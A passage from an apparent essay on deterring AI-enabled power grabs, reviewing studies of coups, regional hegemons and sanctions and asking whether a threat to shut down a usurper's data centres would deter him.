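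A holder's obvious interest in stopping a power grab may matter more than a written commitment to do so. Hiroi and Genna (2023) examined 40 regional organisations from 1945 to 2016 and found that coups were less likely where one member's economy was much larger than the others. They argue that the dominant state wants stable neighbours because it gains the most from trade with them. The effect was stronger where members had no treaty obligation to keep domestic politics stable. Plotters apparently expect a powerful neighbour to be angry even without a treaty. This suggests that the threat would deter better when the holder has a great deal to lose from a bid for dominance than when it has only promised to protect another country's courts.

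These studies concern coups that outsiders wanted to prevent. Langer looks at how outside pressure affects a ruler who is already in power, as a usurper would be after a shutdown. The data cover 156 countries from 1972 to 2013 and include 183 coups in 5,219 country-years, a rate of about 3.5 per cent. After the Cold War, Western sanctions raised the sanctioned country's chance of a coup by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. *International Sanctions and Coups d'État*, apparently a revised version of the same paper, extends the data to 2019 and finds an increase of 7.8 points in the first year. The effect appears mainly in authoritarian states.

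So the officers who could remove a leader don't usually rally round him under sanctions. Langer's explanation is that sanctions make it harder for the ruler to pay the army and the elite. A usurper who had promised his generals an AI boom and then lost the data centres would have a similar problem. However, Langer measures sanctions that were already in force, so the result doesn't show that a threat would have deterred anyone. Governments also tend to impose sanctions on countries that are already unstable, and the statistical controls for this are unlikely to be perfect.

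Even if the effect is real, it isn't quite what the holder wants, because the person most likely to overthrow a usurper who has lost his compute is another officer. That officer would inherit the same data centres and might be just as keen to get them working.
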